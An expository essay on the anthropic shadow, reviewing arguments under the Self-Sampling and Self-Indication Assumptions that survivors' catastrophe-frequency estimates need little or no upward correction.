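# Arguments that the anthropic shadow is absent or small under SSA and SIA

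## The anthropic shadow claim and two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The anthropic shadow is a supposed bias in estimates of how often catastrophes happen. To estimate how often asteroids strike or giant volcanoes erupt, scientists often start by counting the events that left traces on Earth. But a planet can only have observers to do the counting if past catastrophes didn't prevent them from existing, so the count may be too low, especially for the events most likely to kill everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the bias in *Anthropic Shadow* and gave a small mathematical model of it, which built on an earlier one in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007).

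Since 2022, several writers have argued that the bias disappears when one calculates the probabilities correctly. Whether they are right depends partly on how people should treat their own existence as evidence. Philosophers have two main rules for this, which often lead to different conclusions.

### What survivors see

A planet's history can be divided into periods of, say, a million years. In each period, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and life survives it with probability q. Ćirković and colleagues were thinking of catastrophes like the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. According to a disputed hypothesis, that eruption cut the human population to about a thousand. They set p at 0.5 and q at 0.1.

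Suppose 1,000 such planets go through one period. 500 of them have no catastrophe. The other 500 have one, which ends all life on 450 and spares 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance of a catastrophe was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

In general a period can go three ways. It is quiet with chance 1 − p, it brings a catastrophe that life survives with chance pq, and it brings a fatal one with chance p(1 − q). Survivors can rule out the fatal case, so for them the chance that a given past period held a catastrophe is

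pq / (1 − p + pq).

Dividing p by this gives (1 − p + pq)/q, which Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. With their numbers, it is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5.

The result carries over to a long record. The chance that life survives all n periods and that exactly k catastrophes occur is C(n, k)(pq)^k(1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k catastrophes among n periods. Summing over k gives the total chance of survival, (1 − p + pq)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of k catastrophes given survival, which is the ordinary formula for n flips of a biased coin with bias pq/(1 − p + pq) instead of p. Over 22 periods, survivors should therefore expect about two catastrophes in their record, rather than the eleven implied by the underlying rate. As n grows, the observed frequency f settles near 1/11.

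Nobody disputes this arithmetic, which describes what survivors will see, given p. Ćirković and colleagues also claim that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate", so anyone projecting past frequencies into the future must correct them first. Critics, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that this correction follows from the arithmetic.

The size of the supposed error depends mostly on q. With p still at 0.5, the factor is only 1.5 for an event that life survives half the time, but 50.5 for one that life survives one time in a hundred. For a given q, the factor is larger for rarer events, and at p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 it is about 9.9. As q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. At q = 0, no surviving planet has had the disaster, whether its chance per period was one in a million or 99 in a hundred. Ćirković and colleagues concluded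 that for events certain to extinguish humanity, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They put this to work against a well-known safety argument. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider might set off a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. They thought not, because cosmic rays have been producing far more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that vacuum collapse is a q = 0 event, so that the Earth's still being here is worthless as evidence about it. (They accept the other half of the argument, that nature runs many more of these collisions than any accelerator could.)

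Their claim covers only hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are uncertain enough, and whose estimated frequency comes largely from the Earth's own record. The bias mostly doesn't affect estimates of the chance of a black hole collision, for instance, because astronomers can base them on what they know of nearby stars. The "shadow" is the region for very large and very recent events on a chart of past catastrophes by date and severity. It has to be empty, because we wouldn't exist if such a catastrophe had happened. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the record of impact craters may illustrate this, since the biggest craters are missing from recent times. This is weak support, because very large impacts are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none anyway.

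Others had the same worry about their own estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, said that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives "a false sense of security" about planet-sterilising events, because observers will find themselves on a planet that escaped such events however common they are. They instead used the Earth's rather late formation to bound the rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens*, and worried that if a species needs a very long time to become able to study its past, any species that does so will find a long past regardless of the risk. In their simplest model, correcting for this changed their bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction became large only if observers almost never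 arise early, which they thought implausible.

### Three claims under one name

"Anthropic shadow" can mean at least three things, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

The mildest claim is that nobody has their own extinction in their past, because an event that killed everyone for good would leave no one to find its traces. This is undisputed. Thomas, who rejects the other claims, uses "anthropic shadow" only for this set of unobservable histories.

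The anthropic shadow claim also includes advice to adjust past frequencies upwards, and by more for deadlier events. The 5.5 figure is an example. Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes this advice in order to dispute it. On this view, counting past catastrophes gives too low an answer, and the shortfall grows as the chance of surviving one falls. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Anthropic shadow*, combines the advice with the truism. It moves directly from the point that a sufficiently severe event leaves no observable traces to the conclusion that estimates from observed frequencies will be too low, but that conclusion needs its own argument.

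Some people also take the anthropic shadow to mean that survival is no evidence about risk. On this view, humanity's survival of the Cold War is no reason to think the danger of nuclear extinction was small, since nobody would be around to observe the other outcome. This claim doesn't fit very well with the upward adjustment. Multiplying f by 5.5 assumes that f is informative but too low by a known proportion, and if survival is no evidence, there is no informative figure to correct. The two claims agree only at q = 0, where f is always zero and no multiplier can turn it into an estimate.

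The term "anthropic shadow" is sometimes also applied to quantum immortality, the idea that if every quantum outcome happens in some branch of reality, a person will only ever experience the branches in which they live, and so should expect to go on surviving. Miller and Turchin consider this usage incorrect, and they suggest "future anthropic shadow" for the idea that present events may already favour one's survival. Karlin, in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, also applies the term to the future. He supposes that we should expect to be in a history that survives, and infers that a war or some other disaster may be likelier than it looks if it would delay dangerous AI. The 5.5 figure does not depend on any of these predictions about the future, because the 2010 argument is about how to interpret the past.

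### Two rules for evidence about oneself

Whether the upward adjustment is right depends on what a survivor should believe about p after seeing the record. The standard tool for working this out is Bayesian updating. A hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability you give it before taking some piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. You multiply prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability you should give each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. For example, if a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed and it lands heads, the likelihoods are 1/2 and 1, so the odds are now two to one that it has two heads.

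Evidence such as "I exist, and I live on a planet that survived" is awkward because it isn't obvious how probable it is that you, rather than just somebody, would exist on such a planet. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two principles that dominate the subject.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if a possible universe were drawn according to its prior probability, and you were then drawn at random from the observers in it. Bostrom (2002) begins with an easy case in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red, and you are one of the prisoners. You should be 90% confident that your cell is blue. This holds even if nobody assigned the cells by lottery. The prisoners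 could have been there since birth, and the "random draw" only expresses that you have no information about which prisoner you are.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) works the same way, except that you first weight each universe by how many observers it contains, on the grounds that more observers means more chances for one of them to be you.

In the prison both rules give 90%, because the number of prisoners is fixed. They give different answers when the number of people isn't fixed. In Bostrom's example, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it makes one man, with a black beard, and on heads it makes two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake in a dark room knowing all this. Under SSA the chance of heads is still 1/2. Under SIA it is 2/3, since the heads world has twice as many people. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard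 is black. That was certain on tails and had a chance of 1/2 on heads, so it favors tails two to one under both rules. The chance of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 under SSA, and from 2/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

SSA also needs a reference class, the set of observers from which it treats you as a random draw. Bostrom uses examples from the philosopher John Leslie to argue that the class should be fairly broad and include people of both sexes and of different centuries, but it is hard to say where it should stop. The choice can change SSA's answer. If the reference class in the coin-toss case contains only black-bearded men, seeing your black beard gives you no new information, and SSA leaves heads at 1/2 instead of 1/3. (SIA gives 1/2 with either class, because narrowing the class changes the weights and the likelihoods by amounts that cancel.) Brewer and colleagues argue, for their own method, which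 includes an SSA-style draw, that the choice makes no difference to substantive conclusions so long as the class is large enough for the question being asked. By that standard, a class of black-bearded men is too small for a question about beards.

### The doomsday argument

The best-known conflict between the two rules concerns how long humanity will last. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument, and Richard Gott and John Leslie developed it in the 1990s, according to Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996).

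Suppose that there will be either 1 billion or 1 trillion humans in total, and that you find the two equally likely before considering your own place among them. Everyone is numbered in order of birth, and you learn that your number is 300 million, which is possible on both hypotheses. The chance that a randomly chosen human has exactly that number is one in a billion if the total is 1 billion, and one in a trillion if it is 1 trillion. Under SSA, the evidence therefore favours the smaller total by 1000 to 1. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also 1000 to 1, which gives the smaller total a probability of just over 99.9%.

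Under SIA, the odds instead start at 1000:1 in favour of the trillion-person universe, because it has a thousand times as many observers. Learning your number then shifts the odds by 1000:1 the other way, so you finish at even odds, the same as in the ordinary prior.

The totals in this example are too small for the real world. Brewer and colleagues note that people alive today are around fifty-billionth in the order of human births, which rules out a total of one billion, but the same reasoning applies to larger totals. Under SSA, a hypothesis on which N humans ever live gets a likelihood proportional to 1/N if N is at least as large as your own place in that order, and zero otherwise. The likelihood ratio between totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion is therefore also 1000:1 in favor of the smaller total.

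Both answers have difficulties. Many people find it hard to believe that a birth number could be such strong evidence about the future. Bostrom says that SIA "annihilates" the argument, but he still rejects SIA. Its best-known difficulty is the "presumptuous philosopher", who becomes nearly certain that the universe is crowded just because a crowded universe offers more chances to exist.

The choice between SSA and SIA affects estimates of extinction risk because a fatal catastrophe reduces the number of people who ever live. Other things equal, a universe with a high p has fewer observers than one with a low p, so under SIA, but not SSA, you lean towards a low p before examining any craters. Thomas observes that the small literature on the anthropic shadow does not openly discuss this choice.

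## The argument that the selection effect cancels out

Much of the case against the anthropic shadow doesn't require a choice between SSA and SIA. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a June 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Crisford made this part of the case using an example in which nobody dies.

### A planet with a blue sky

On a hypothetical planet, a catastrophe occurs with probability p in each period, as before, but never kills anyone. Instead, each catastrophe turns the blue sky permanently green with probability 1 − q. After n periods the sky is still blue, and the inhabitants find traces of k catastrophes. Should they worry that k is misleadingly low?

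The argument for the anthropic shadow carries over almost unchanged. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, and at q = 0 they have had none. These people live under a blue sky, so they should apparently raise their estimate of p to correct for this.

Crisford replies that the inhabitants should ignore the sky's colour. Given k catastrophes, the chance that none of them changed the colour is q^k, whether catastrophes are common on this planet or it has just had bad luck, so the colour adds no information about p. If history ran a thousand times, the people who still had blue skies would on average undercount. But a blue sky is also more likely when p is low, which lowers the estimate by exactly as much as correcting for the undercount raises it.

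If the catastrophes kill everyone instead of changing the sky, all the probabilities stay the same. A defender of the anthropic shadow therefore has to explain why extinction is different. Jonas Moss suggested one possible difference in the comments under the post: people could have seen a green sky, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. Another is that the universe may contain many inhabited planets, though Crisford thought this could preserve the shadow only with a very particular reference class. Burock (2025) argues more broadly in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the logic of anthropic selection applies to any entities subject to uncertain selection and has no special tie to observers.

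### The algebra

The earlier formula for the chance that k catastrophes occur in n periods and life survives them all can be rearranged as

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k.

Everything before the multiplication sign is the chance of k heads in n flips of a coin with bias p. The remaining factor, q^k, does not contain p, so it is the same for every hypothesis about p and cancels when you normalize the posterior. The likelihood therefore peaks at p = k/n, the observed frequency, as it would for the coin.

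The same quantity also equals the chance of surviving, (1 − p + pq)^n, multiplied by the chance of k catastrophes given survival. The upward adjustment comes from using only the second factor.

Take n = 20, k = 2 and q = 0.1, so that the observed frequency is 0.1.

| p | Chance of surviving | Chance of two catastrophes, given survival | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0047 | 0.0019 |
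| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.0029 |
| 0.3 | 0.0018 | 0.15 | 0.00028 |
| 0.526 | 0.0000027 | 0.29 | 0.00000076 |

Someone who takes survival for granted will consider only the chance of the record given survival, which peaks at p ≈ 0.53, more than five times the observed frequency. That chance is about 15 times as high at p = 0.53 as at p = 0.1. But the chance of surviving is (1 − 0.9p)^20, which is about 0.15 at p = 0.1 and about 0.000003 at p = 0.53, a ratio of about 57,000 to 1 in favour of the lower value. Multiplying the two factors moves the peak back to 0.1, which is favoured over 0.53 by about 3,800 to 1, the same odds that a coin would give if it landed heads twice in 20 flips.

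Ćirković and colleagues wrote down this formula before critics of the shadow did, when they extended their model to many periods. They put a uniform prior on p and q and derived a posterior proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) q^k. They printed the normalising constant upside down, but this doesn't affect the posterior's shape. Whatever q is, the posterior is highest at p = k/n, so by their own equation a survivor should not correct the observed frequency.

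They then suggested simulating many worlds, and predicted that the values of p and q among the survivors would be "strongly biased". That is right, but the bias is towards safer worlds, so survivors have a reason to think their own world is one of the safer ones.

When q is unknown, surviving catastrophes also provides evidence about q. With the uniform prior, surviving two catastrophes raises the average estimate of q from 1/2 to 3/4, while the estimate of p still depends only on the count. Survivors of several catastrophes therefore have some reason to think the next one is less likely to be fatal, which for a given p lowers their estimate of the chance of extinction per period, p(1 − q). If k = 0, survival provides no evidence about q.

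### Base-rate neglect

In a 2024 working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thomas reached the same conclusion as Crisford. He also considers the mistake a form of base-rate neglect.

The standard example of base-rate neglect is a medical test. Suppose that 9,990 out of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that the test misses 1% of cases and never gives a false positive. About 100 sick patients and all 10 healthy ones will test negative. A negative result is strong evidence of health, since it is 100 times more likely for a healthy patient than for a sick one, but a patient who gets one is still about 91% likely to be sick. Someone who concludes from the test result alone that the patient is probably healthy is ignoring how common the disease is.

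A survivor knows that no catastrophe was fatal and that catastrophes occurred with frequency f. Thomas agrees with the defenders of the shadow that, for someone who already knows the first fact, learning f is strong evidence for a p well above f. The most favoured value is f/(q + (1 − q)f), which gives 0.53 in the example above and 1/2 when f is 1/11 and q is 0.1. But knowing that life survived n periods has already made this person confident that p is near zero, and learning f raises their estimate to about f. A longer record strengthens both effects, so it doesn't make the upward adjustment outweigh the downward one.

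The cancellation is easier to see if we consider the evidence in the other order. Someone who first learns f will estimate p at about f. If they then learn that none of the catastrophes was fatal, they have no reason to change their estimate.

This also explains how the 5.5 figure can be calculated correctly and still mislead survivors who use it to estimate p from f. If survivors know that p is 1/2, they should expect f to be near 1/11. But most survivors who observe an f of 1/11 come from planets where p was much lower than 1/2 (unless the prior made such planets extremely rare), so they shouldn't generally infer that p is near 1/2.

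At q = 0, Thomas's conclusion is the opposite of the advice to have no confidence in the historical record. A survivor who finds no fatal events in a long past should think them rare. Zero is probably an underestimate of p, but only as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean in both cases is 1/(n + 2). By this reasoning, Hut and Rees were entitled to treat the Earth's continued existence as evidence against vacuum collapse.

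Thomas thinks people find the shadow convincing because of a misleading analogy with biased samples. In the analogy, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing from this about how many small fish there are, because they would have slipped through. Similarly, a survivor seems to learn nothing about fatal events from a clean record.

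But suppose Sarah knows that whoever made the net designed it to catch every fish in that pond. The big holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. She can't catch small fish in either version, so the conclusion depends on whether the size of the holes is itself evidence about the fish. Similarly, by the calculation above, the fact that survivors are still around after n periods is evidence about p.

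Survivorship bias works similarly. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be very good evidence. Thomas claims only that calling something survivorship bias doesn't settle which case it resembles, not that humanity's position exactly matches either one.

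### From a coin to a supervolcano

The algebra assumes that a survivor may treat p as the chance of a catastrophe in each past period, just as a coin-flipper would. To defend this assumption, Thomas starts with the case of an ordinary coin and changes one feature at a time until he reaches the case of a planet with survivors.

In Ordinary Coin, Jacob flips a coin n times and gets heads with frequency f. If n is large, he should be confident that the coin's chance of heads is close to f.

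In Barking Dog, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the flips and barks with probability 1 − q each time she sees heads. She never barks. Her silence would be evidence of few heads if Jacob hadn't counted them, but he has, so he can ignore it, as in the blue sky example.

In The Martians, possible eruptions on Earth replace the coin flips, and a fatal eruption replaces a bark. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns that eruptions occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. Unlike Gemma's barking, a fatal eruption would have changed how many people ever live.

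The last case, Supervolcano, is about Jack, who lives on Earth. Each planet has one person per generation, and Jack and Jill are both in the nth generation. Jack sees the same record as Jill, but he wouldn't exist if any of the eruptions had been fatal.

Thomas argues that Jack and Jill should agree about p because they can share nearly all their evidence. Both can know q, the full history of eruptions, and that Jack and Jill each exist. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack. This could affect his estimate only if he were more likely to be Jack at some values of p than at others. But given the shared evidence, there is exactly one Jack and one Jill at every value of p, and the natural view is that he is equally likely to be either.

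Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, has to learn that there is an nth Earthling, and that before Jack knew which planet he was on, he might have been Jill. Thomas therefore rejects the objection that Jack knows without looking that no eruption was fatal, whereas Jill has to find out. Only Jill could have discovered a dead Earth, but both in fact found a living one.

### Where a critic can object

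The step from Barking Dog to The Martians is the most controversial, because it depends on how people should treat chances that affect population size. Thomas relies on a version of the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that your confidence in an event should normally match its known chance. Thomas developed a version of this rule earlier, in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), and used it against the doomsday argument.

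Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever live, 10 if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and Jacob exists either way. If Jacob has forgotten who he is and gives heads a probability of 1/2, then learning that he is Jacob must raise it to 10/11, because he had a 1/10 chance of being Jacob if the coin landed heads and a 1/100 chance if it landed tails. If he instead gives heads 1/2 once he knows he is Jacob, he must have given it 1/11 before. His probability can match the coin's known chance of 1/2 before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

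Thomas matches it after you know who you are, because that is everyone's ordinary situation. He thinks it would be absurd if people had to know how coin flips affect the future population before they could estimate a coin's bias. He would accept whatever this implies for the strange situation of not knowing who you are.

This means he doesn't have to argue for SIA, but his position still isn't neutral between SIA and SSA. SIA also gives 1/11, by weighting the two worlds by their populations, while SSA gives 1/2 before Jacob knows who he is and 10/11 afterwards. Lukas Finnveden noted in a September 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that Thomas in effect rejects SSA here. A supporter of SSA can therefore refuse the step and conclude that Jill should lean towards values of p that imply fewer people, as in the doomsday argument.

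Finnveden also pointed out that Jack and Jill will still agree, so long as they use the same reference class and it doesn't treat them differently. Rejecting Thomas's chance principle can therefore change the estimate of p, but it doesn't give special importance to the fact that Jack couldn't have observed his own extinction.

Thomas's paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and an online bibliography kept by Pablo Stafforini still listed only the institute's version in April 2026. The paper also seems to have received no academic reply in 2025 or 2026, though some recent work is relevant to the disputed step.

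Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, imagines identical people in a random selection of numbered cells, none of whom can see their own number. An outsider telephones one particular cell and somebody answers. The two now have the same information, so Barlow proposes that they should agree about the world outside, much as Jack and Jill should. Under a rival principle, the people in the cells should match their credences to the known chances before they learn which cell they are in. Barlow proves that, if people also consider themselves equally likely to be in any occupied cell, the two principles conflict whenever the number of occupants is random. Barlow sees strong reasons to give up the rival principle, but notes that other writers have rejected principles like the telephone one. A critic of Thomas could also reject it, but would then have to say that two people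 who have shared everything they know should still disagree.

Brewer and colleagues' method for questions about alien life is also consistent with the cancellation. They multiply the probability that a particular person exists by the probability of drawing that person from everyone who exists. For someone on a planet that could have died, the probability of existing includes the planet's chance of survival, the factor that the upward adjustment leaves out. Their answer would differ from Thomas's only because the draw favours smaller populations.

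### Two published estimates recalculated

Thomas applies the same reasoning to two well-known attempts to correct for the shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* would be a million times less likely to survive 200,000 years, as it has, at a rate of 6.9 × 10^−5 (about 1 in 14,000 per year) than at a rate close to zero.

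Their correction assumes that humans survive long enough to be able to study their own past. In the most extreme of their four models, reaching that point always takes a fixed number of years, s, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − s)). If s is 190,000, only the last 10,000 years count as evidence, and the record is half as likely at a rate of 6.9 × 10^−5 per year as at a rate near zero. If s is 200,000, the record can't rule out any rate.

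Thomas objects that surviving long enough to produce observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The probability that the species survives for t years and observers appear in that time is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within t years if the species survives that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that the timing of observers is independent of the extinction rate, so that chance doesn't depend on μ. The correction for the selection effect therefore cancels out in all four models, leaving the original bound.

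In practice this changes little, since they expected the bias to be small. But to dismiss the fixed-time model, they needed evidence, such as signs of art and advanced tools in Africa 164,000 years ago, which suggest that observers could have arisen much earlier. If Thomas is right, the bound would hold even if observers couldn't have arisen earlier.

The change is larger for Tegmark and Bostrom, whose bound relies on the Earth's late formation rather than its survival. Frequent planet-sterilising events would leave nearly all observers on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the typical time between these events were under 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of being on a planet that formed so late. They therefore took 2.5 billion years as a lower bound at 95% confidence.

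Thomas puts the survival evidence back in. He treats the times at which planets form and observers evolve as independent of the sterilising events, so they contribute only a constant factor. That leaves the chance that our region of space has lasted the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which is e^(−13.7/T) if the typical time between events is T billion years. This chance falls to 5% when T is about 4.6, which Thomas gives as 4.5, so the lower bound rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Applying the same formula at 99.9% confidence raises Tegmark and Bostrom's bound from 1.1 to about 2 billion years.

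The story of Jack and Jill doesn't fit vacuum collapse well, because a collapse would destroy Mars too and leave nobody in Jill's position. Thomas's argument requires Jack to reason the same way whether or not Jill exists. For a single region of space, the algebra supports this. But if there are very many inhabited regions, some will contain survivors at almost any rate of collapse, and what those survivors should believe depends on the choice between SSA and SIA.

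## What SSA and SIA say about having survived

A supporter of SSA can reject Thomas's rule about known chances, but that alone doesn't show that there is an anthropic shadow. Whether there is one depends on what a survivor should believe under SSA. Jessica Taylor worked this out in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a July 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. She had assumed that SSA would support the shadow in a universe with a single inhabited planet, but found that it doesn't.

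### One planet

Taylor tests the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of how dangerous it was. In her model, there is one inhabited planet, which is either high-risk or low-risk, and a cold war may or may not happen there. If it does, the chance of extinction is 99% on a high-risk planet and 10% on a low-risk one. (In the earlier notation, a cold war is a catastrophe, and q is either 0.01 or 0.9.) She treats the four possible types of world as equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

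| World | Prior | People (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 0.2475 | 1 |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 0.0025 | 2 |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 0.025 | 1 |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 0.225 | 2 |
| High risk, no cold war | 0.25 | 2 |
| Low risk, no cold war | 0.25 | 2 |

Before you know when you live, SSA leaves the probability of high risk at its prior of 50%. SIA multiplies each world's prior by the number of people in it, which lowers the probability of high risk to 43.6%, because the worlds that end early have fewer people and are mostly high-risk.

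Then you learn that you live after a cold war, which leaves only the second and fourth rows. Half the people in each of those worlds live after the war, so the fact that you do doesn't favour either world. Under both rules, the odds are 0.225 to 0.0025, or 90:1 in favour of low risk. The probability of high risk falls to 1.1%. If survival were no evidence, it would still be 50%.

Suppose that a universe contains N people, and that m of them have exactly your evidence. SSA multiplies the universe's prior by m/N, the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of those m. SIA first multiplies the prior by N, so its result is the prior times m. This gives Taylor's general rule that SSA and SIA can differ only if the universes that are still possible after the evidence have different populations. Here both have two billion people, so SSA and SIA agree. Changing the post-war population to five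 billion makes no difference, since it changes in both.

Real survivors don't know how many people are still to come. The economist Philip Trammell gave an example of this in September 2024, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Thomas's paper. A world lasts at most three years, with one person in each. At the end of each year, a supervolcano has either a 1/2 or a 1/10 chance of ending the world, and the two chances are equally likely at the outset. For someone in year 2, the probability of the higher risk is about 0.40 under SSA and 0.36 under SIA. If the world can last only two years, the probability is 0.36 under both. The possible third year causes this difference because it is more likely to happen if the risk is low. But under both rules, surviving the first year is evidence that the risk is low.

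### Survival as ordinary evidence

SIA gives the same answer an outsider would reach by ordinary Bayesian updating. The expected number of people living after the war is a billion times the chance of survival, so SIA multiplies the prior by that chance. If there are a hundred such planets instead of one, the expected number is a hundred times as large on every hypothesis, and the factor cancels. A wider reference class increases N but doesn't change m. Someone who accepts SIA therefore doesn't need to know how many inhabited planets there are or which observers belong in the class. Crisford reached the same conclusion in an appendix to *Against Anthropic Shadow*.

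Ordinary evidence can still be weak. Taylor's 90:1 ratio comes from comparing two very different risks. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) gives a more realistic calculation. It starts from an estimated 1% yearly chance of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis, then updates that estimate on 62 years without one. The best guess falls to about 0.64% with a broad prior, but only to 0.986% with a narrow one. Someone who says those 62 years prove very little may simply have a narrow prior, and needs no theory about observers.

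SIA still faces the presumptuous philosopher objection. If two physical theories fit every observation equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation, SIA makes that one a trillion times as likely before anyone does an experiment. The drop from 50% to 43.6% in Taylor's model is a mild example of the same effect. SIA also gives no well-defined answer for infinite universes, as Taylor acknowledges.

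Nine years before the shadow paper, Ćirković, who later defended the shadow, argued in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) that several arguments for SIA were flawed or inconclusive. For someone unconvinced by SIA, only SSA's implications matter, and these change when there are more planets.

### A hundred planets

Lukas Finnveden doesn't believe in the anthropic shadow, but in the comments on Taylor's post he suggested that one could still derive it by using SSA, assuming that many planets exist at once and all share the same level of risk, and choosing a narrow reference class.

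Suppose there are 100 planets, each with a cold war. If the shared risk is high, 99 populations die out and one survives. If it is low, 10 die out and 90 survive. As before, each planet has a billion people before the war and each survivor has a billion after it. The share of all people who live after a war is then 1/101 in the high-risk universe and 90/190 in the low-risk one. With everyone in the reference class, SSA favours low risk by about 48:1, while SIA still gives 90:1. The ratios differ because the high-risk universe has 101 billion people and the low-risk one has 190 billion, and SSA gives each person in a smaller universe a larger share of that universe's probability.

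So far this is only a modest reduction. But suppose that the class contains only people who live after a cold war. Everyone in it is then certain to find that their planet survived, whatever the risk. SSA doesn't update at all and leaves high risk at 50%, exactly as the shadow's defenders say. Taylor accepted this result, though she found the class an odd choice. (SIA with the same class starts at 90:1 and stays there.)

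The narrow class isn't enough without many planets. With one planet, a high-risk universe has only a 1% chance of containing anyone in the class, compared with 90% for a low-risk one. SSA draws only from universes that contain someone in the class, so the odds are again 90:1 in favour of low risk. The table gives these odds for numbers of planets between one and many, assuming each planet's fate is independent instead of exactly 99 or 10 planets dying.

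| Planets | SIA | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only post-war people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 52 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 48 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 48 | 1.0 |

The last column is the chance that at least one planet survives if the risk is low, divided by the same chance if the risk is high. With enough planets, at least one almost certainly survives either way, so survival is almost no evidence about the level of risk.

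The planets also have to share a risk level. Suppose instead that one universe has 100 high-risk planets and 100 low-risk ones, and that one high-risk planet and 90 low-risk planets survive the wars. A survivor should then think it 90 times as likely that their own planet is low-risk, under SIA and under SSA with either reference class. Finnveden pointed out that adding a large population that doesn't depend on how the wars turn out can also close the gap. In the 100-planet example, adding a trillion such people to the class of everyone raises SSA's odds from 48:1 to 83:1.

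The mixed universe seems to be the better model for nuclear war. Taylor's examples of what might make a planet risky are human tendencies towards conflict and the social systems of the powers involved, and there is no reason to expect these to be the same among aliens. But the rate of vacuum collapse would presumably depend on laws of physics that are the same everywhere. Ember Reed argues that the existence of many worlds would undercut the inference from our survival to a low risk of nuclear war, much as it undercuts the inference from a life-friendly universe to God. On the calculations above, many worlds could completely undercut the inference from survival under SSA only if they all had our level of risk and the reference class left out the people who lived before the danger.

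### What remains with everyone in the class

Finnveden raised the many-planet problem again in the 2024 discussion of Thomas's paper. Trammell replied that the gap between 48:1 and 90:1 (or its equivalent in their example) is real, but is just the effect described by the doomsday argument and shouldn't be called an anthropic shadow.

In his simpler case, there is either a 50% risk of extinction after the first of two periods or no risk, and the two possibilities are equally likely. One person lives on each surviving planet in each period. If there is only one planet, the person in period 1 assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risk being 50% under SIA but 3/5 under SSA, because a risky world is more likely to have nobody in period 2. For someone in period 2, the probability is 1/3 under both.

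| Probability of the 50% risk | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, one or two planets | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SSA, one planet | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| SSA, two planets | 17/29 | 7/19 |

(Trammell's comment gives 5/8 instead of 17/29, but the expression printed beside it comes to 17/29.)

With two planets, a survivor who uses SSA ends at about 0.37, slightly above SIA's 0.33, even though surviving shifts the odds further towards safety under SSA. The shift under SSA is a factor of 3 on one planet and about 2.4 on two, compared with 2 under SIA. A factor of 2 is also how far you should move after a dry day if you were unsure whether the daily chance of rain was 50% or zero. SSA's survivors finish with a higher estimate of the risk only because they started with a higher one. They accepted the doomsday argument in period 1, and in period 2 they have to give up all or part of it.

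The 100-planet case works the same way. SSA with everyone in the reference class favours high risk by 1.9:1 before the war and low risk by 48:1 afterwards. This 90-fold change is the same as under SIA.

I would expect most people who reject the doomsday argument to be satisfied with this.

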